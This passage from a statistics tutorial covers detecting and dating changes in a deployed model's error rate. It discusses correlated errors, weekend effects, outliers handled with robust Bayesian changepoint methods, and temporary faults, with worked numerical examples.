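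Someone looking for the cause would most like to know the date of first departure, but the data contain very little information about it. The first 200 cases of the climb provide only about 0.15 units of log evidence in total. *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes* (2014) estimates this date by testing longer and longer stretches from the start of the record for any change. In principle, the test finds no change in stretches that end before the departure and finds one in those that end after it. But when the change starts this gradually, the test would still find no change for hundreds of cases after the departure.

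Assuming a shape for the climb makes it easier to date. An analyst who fits a straight line to all 1,000 cases can extend it back to 10 per cent and date the departure with a standard error of about 200 cases. The same line gives the date the rate passed 12 per cent with a standard error of about 150 cases. If the climb was a curve, the estimated departure date is distorted most, because it depends on the part of the line where the data are least informative.

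*Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?* (2020) studies the tolerance date, which it calls the first relevant deviation. How accurately this date can be estimated depends on how the mean approaches the limit. If the error rate crossed 12 per cent at half the speed, misestimating the rate by the same amount would put the date off by twice as much.

*Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) tests whether a series has passed such a limit at all. The test compares the series' average over a reference period with later averages over windows of many lengths, and allows for gradual change, jumps and correlated errors. The paper's example is global temperature, for which the Paris Agreement gives a limit of 1.5 degrees. Where no limit is obvious, an analyst can find the largest one that the test still shows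 was passed, which gives a deviation that the data clearly support.

For most operators, the tolerance date is the most useful to estimate. It marks the point from which decisions need review, and its meaning doesn't depend on how the drift began. The date of first departure is worth trying to estimate when someone suspects a specific cause, such as the start of a staged release, and can assume a shape for the drift. The abrupt-change date is a poor substitute for either, because nothing happened at case 450 and the estimate depends on when the analyst made it.

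### Errors that come in groups

Most guarantees on false alarms assume independent cases. Anthropic's routing in 2025 was "sticky", so if a user's request went to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. Healthy traffic can also be correlated, for instance when a user asks several versions of one difficult question.

Suppose every user sends five requests in a row, and all five succeed or fail together. The error rate is still 10 per cent. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 20 per cent adds 0.693 for each error, so two users in a row whose requests fail add 6.93, which is just over the threshold of log 1,000. The first such pair takes 110 users to appear on average. The average run length is therefore at most 550 cases, compared with more than 30,000 when the cases are independent. Each false alarm also produces a false onset date, usually that of the first request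 from a user whose requests all failed.

Correlation that fades gradually has a similar effect. If the correlation between values is φ one step apart, φ² two steps apart and so on, the variance of a long average is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be if the values were independent. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, discuss a proposed surge in global warming after the change of trend around 1974. The temperature record has a φ of about 0.53, which makes the factor 3.3. Once the model includes this correlation, the surge is no longer statistically significant, and it would have to be at least 55 per cent larger to be detectable. Dating errors grow by about the same factor as the variance, so a φ of 0.53 would increase the classifier's typical dating error from 19 cases to about 60.

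Correlation is hard to estimate because a real change looks like correlation. If the mean of independent data shifts by one standard deviation halfway through a record, neighbouring values across the whole record have a correlation of about 0.2. An analyst who ignores the shift will overestimate φ and may then dismiss the shift as correlated noise. Grantham and colleagues therefore fit changepoints, correlation, trends and seasonal patterns together. They choose between explanations with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with fit and worsens by log n for each parameter, where n is the number of observations.

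*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) estimates the correlation without knowing where the changes are. The analyst then predicts each value from the values before it and looks for changes in the prediction errors, which are nearly independent. In the paper's simulations, two standard methods found too many changes when they ignored the correlation and did better when applied to the prediction errors.

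Another way to correct for correlated data is to scale a statistic by the *long-run variance*, which includes the correlation between observations. Bastian and Dette estimate this variance from the differences between the averages of neighbouring blocks, so slow drift hardly affects the estimate. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) tried this scaling on many streams at once. The scaling worked when the shift was fairly large and the correlation was not too strong.

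*Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (Ellens, Kuhn and colleagues, 2013) derives moving-window thresholds that keep the false-alarm probability of each window near a chosen level. False alarms would still add up over many windows, as they do in the hydrological test.

### Simulating in blocks

An operator without a formula for the correlation can simulate healthy streams by drawing blocks of consecutive cases at random from the healthy record and joining them. The blocks are kept whole because drawing single cases would break up the correlated groups. In the example of five requests per user, the natural block is one user's requests. Running the monitor on these streams gives a realistic average run length. It can also estimate the chance of no alarm before a given date, which Saha and Ramdas need for their confidence sets.

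Simulation would show that the CUSUM threshold has to be five times as high, 34.5 instead of 6.9, to restore the average run length. The higher threshold doesn't recover the lost information. Five identical outcomes carry only as much information as one, so the average delay grows from about 140 cases to about 700.

Blocks have to be longer than the correlation lasts, but there must be enough of them to produce varied streams. Twenty blocks of 50 cases will produce many streams made of the same few bursts. A healthy record of 1,000 cases also contains little information about bursts that occur once in 30,000 cases. Simulating false alarms is not enough to get a confidence set that allows for correlation, because the test of each candidate date has to allow for it too.

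A method that tolerates mild correlation can still give unreliable intervals for the date when the correlation is strong. *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis* (2026) tested its intervals with correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Coverage stayed reasonably close to the target when the correlation was mild and became unstable when it was stronger, and false peaks appeared in the search for changes.

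### Weekends, holidays and clock changes

A seasonal pattern can cause regular false alarms. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 8 per cent on weekdays and 15 per cent at weekends, an average of 10 per cent over the week. The weekend rate is just high enough to make the same CUSUM climb. With 1,000 cases a day, it gains almost 8 units over an average weekend, more than the threshold of 6.9. It will therefore raise a false alarm on most weekends and usually date the onset to a Saturday or Sunday.

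The operator can correct for this by comparing each case with the healthy rate for the same day of the week. In a block simulation, the blocks should be whole weeks. Both approaches need several weeks of healthy data, and a model deployed last month has only about four.

Irregular calendars are harder to account for. Chen and Wu (2025), in *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series*, analysed hourly searches about American share prices, with a separate term for each hour of the day. They left out Fridays and weekends, whose daily patterns differ, but some of the changes they found still coincided with the switches to and from daylight saving time. Such a switch can move the daily pattern in the data by an hour while people behave much as before. An analyst monitoring a model used in several countries could meet this problem more than once each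 season.

### Outliers and robust Bayesian methods

Log scores, response times and graded scores can contain outliers, unlike a record of right and wrong answers. One extreme value can create a false onset in Adams and MacKay's Bayesian online changepoint detection.

Suppose the current run predicts values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new run predicts mean 0 and standard deviation 10 because it has no data yet. A value of 6 is almost impossible under the current run but ordinary under a new one, so it is about 5.5 million times as probable if a new run has just begun. With a prior chance of change of 1 in 1,000, the odds in favour of an onset at that single observation are roughly 5,500 to 1.

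One might expect a model with heavier tails to solve this. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, explain why it helps very little. Heavier tails raise the outlier's probability under the new run as well as the old, and the onset depends on the ratio. Instead they replace each probability density f in the update with

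exp(fᵝ/β − c)

where β is a small positive number and c depends on the model's predictions but not on the value observed. As f approaches zero, this factor levels off above zero, so one surprising value can do only limited damage to the current run. With β = 0.15, the value of 6 favours a new run by a factor of only about 45. The odds are then 22 to 1 against an onset. However extreme the value, the factor in this example never exceeds 75. Knoblauch and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where a suitable choice of β and hazard rate ensures that no single outlier can make a changepoint the more probable explanation.

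One test used the same well data as Adams and MacKay but kept the outliers that most researchers remove. The standard method marked eight outliers as changepoints even when it chose the most probable division of the whole record, and more than 40 per cent of its changepoints were false. The robust method marked none of the outliers. On nitrogen oxide readings from 29 stations in London, the robust method found one change, which matched the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003. More than 90 per cent of the standard method's changes in the London data counted as false, though this figure is less certain because nobody has a complete list of the real changes in London's air.

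The robust update is slow because each step requires several approximations. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) uses a different measure of fit that gives exact updates for many common models, and its method ran more than ten times as fast. On Dow Jones index data from a sudden crash in April 2013, the standard method found three changepoints, while the new method found none.

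No algorithm, however robust, can reliably detect small shifts when some of the data may be corrupted. If up to 2 per cent of labels may be wrong in any way, bad labelling alone could raise the recorded error rate from 10 to 11 per cent, and collecting more data would not distinguish that from a real rise. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, derive the smallest detectable shift for measurements in general. If the uncontaminated data are assumed only to have finite variance, this shift is of the order of the square root of the contaminated share, so 1 per cent contamination can hide shifts of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Contamination also delays the detection of very large shifts, because a monitor designed to discount extreme values needs several of them before it signals a change.

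These methods do not correct for correlation. In the example of users who each make five requests, no single error is surprising, so a robust update does not discount any of them.

### Temporary faults

Chen and Wu model a temporary fault, such as one that lasts four days, separately from outliers and lasting changes. They call it a *collective anomaly*, in which conditions change, stay changed for at most a set number of observations, and then return to what they were. Their algorithm estimates the start and end of each anomaly, removes it, and keeps searching for the latest lasting change.

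In 1,000 simulated series with both kinds of change, 29 per cent of the lasting changes reported by Adams and MacKay's method were real, compared with 94 and 93 per cent for the two versions of Chen and Wu's method. All three found about 97 per cent of the real changes. The test was fairly easy, since every shift was at least four standard deviations and the maximum length of an anomaly was set to its true value. Setting it too low made the results clearly worse, while setting it too high did little harm.

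It takes time to tell a temporary change from a lasting one, because the data look the same until someone reverses the change. On the search data, Chen and Wu waited for at least 32 further hourly values before confirming an anomaly, and their average delay was 92 hours. Anthropic's short-answer instruction lasted about four days, so an operator with a similar delay would have learned that the fault was temporary at about the time it ended.

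An operator should keep the start and end dates of a temporary fault even if the algorithm removes it from the search as an anomaly, because it is still a misfit and users received the bad answers. Recognising a return to normal also helps, since the method of Adams and MacKay has to learn the healthy behaviour again from the prior after a repair. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) describes a model that keeps a library of reusable past regimes and limits the influence of outliers on both the regimes and the switches between them. With the invented rates for spring 2026, such a model could in principle label 10 to 15 April as the same healthy state as February, and treat the rise on 16 April as a new fault with its own onset.
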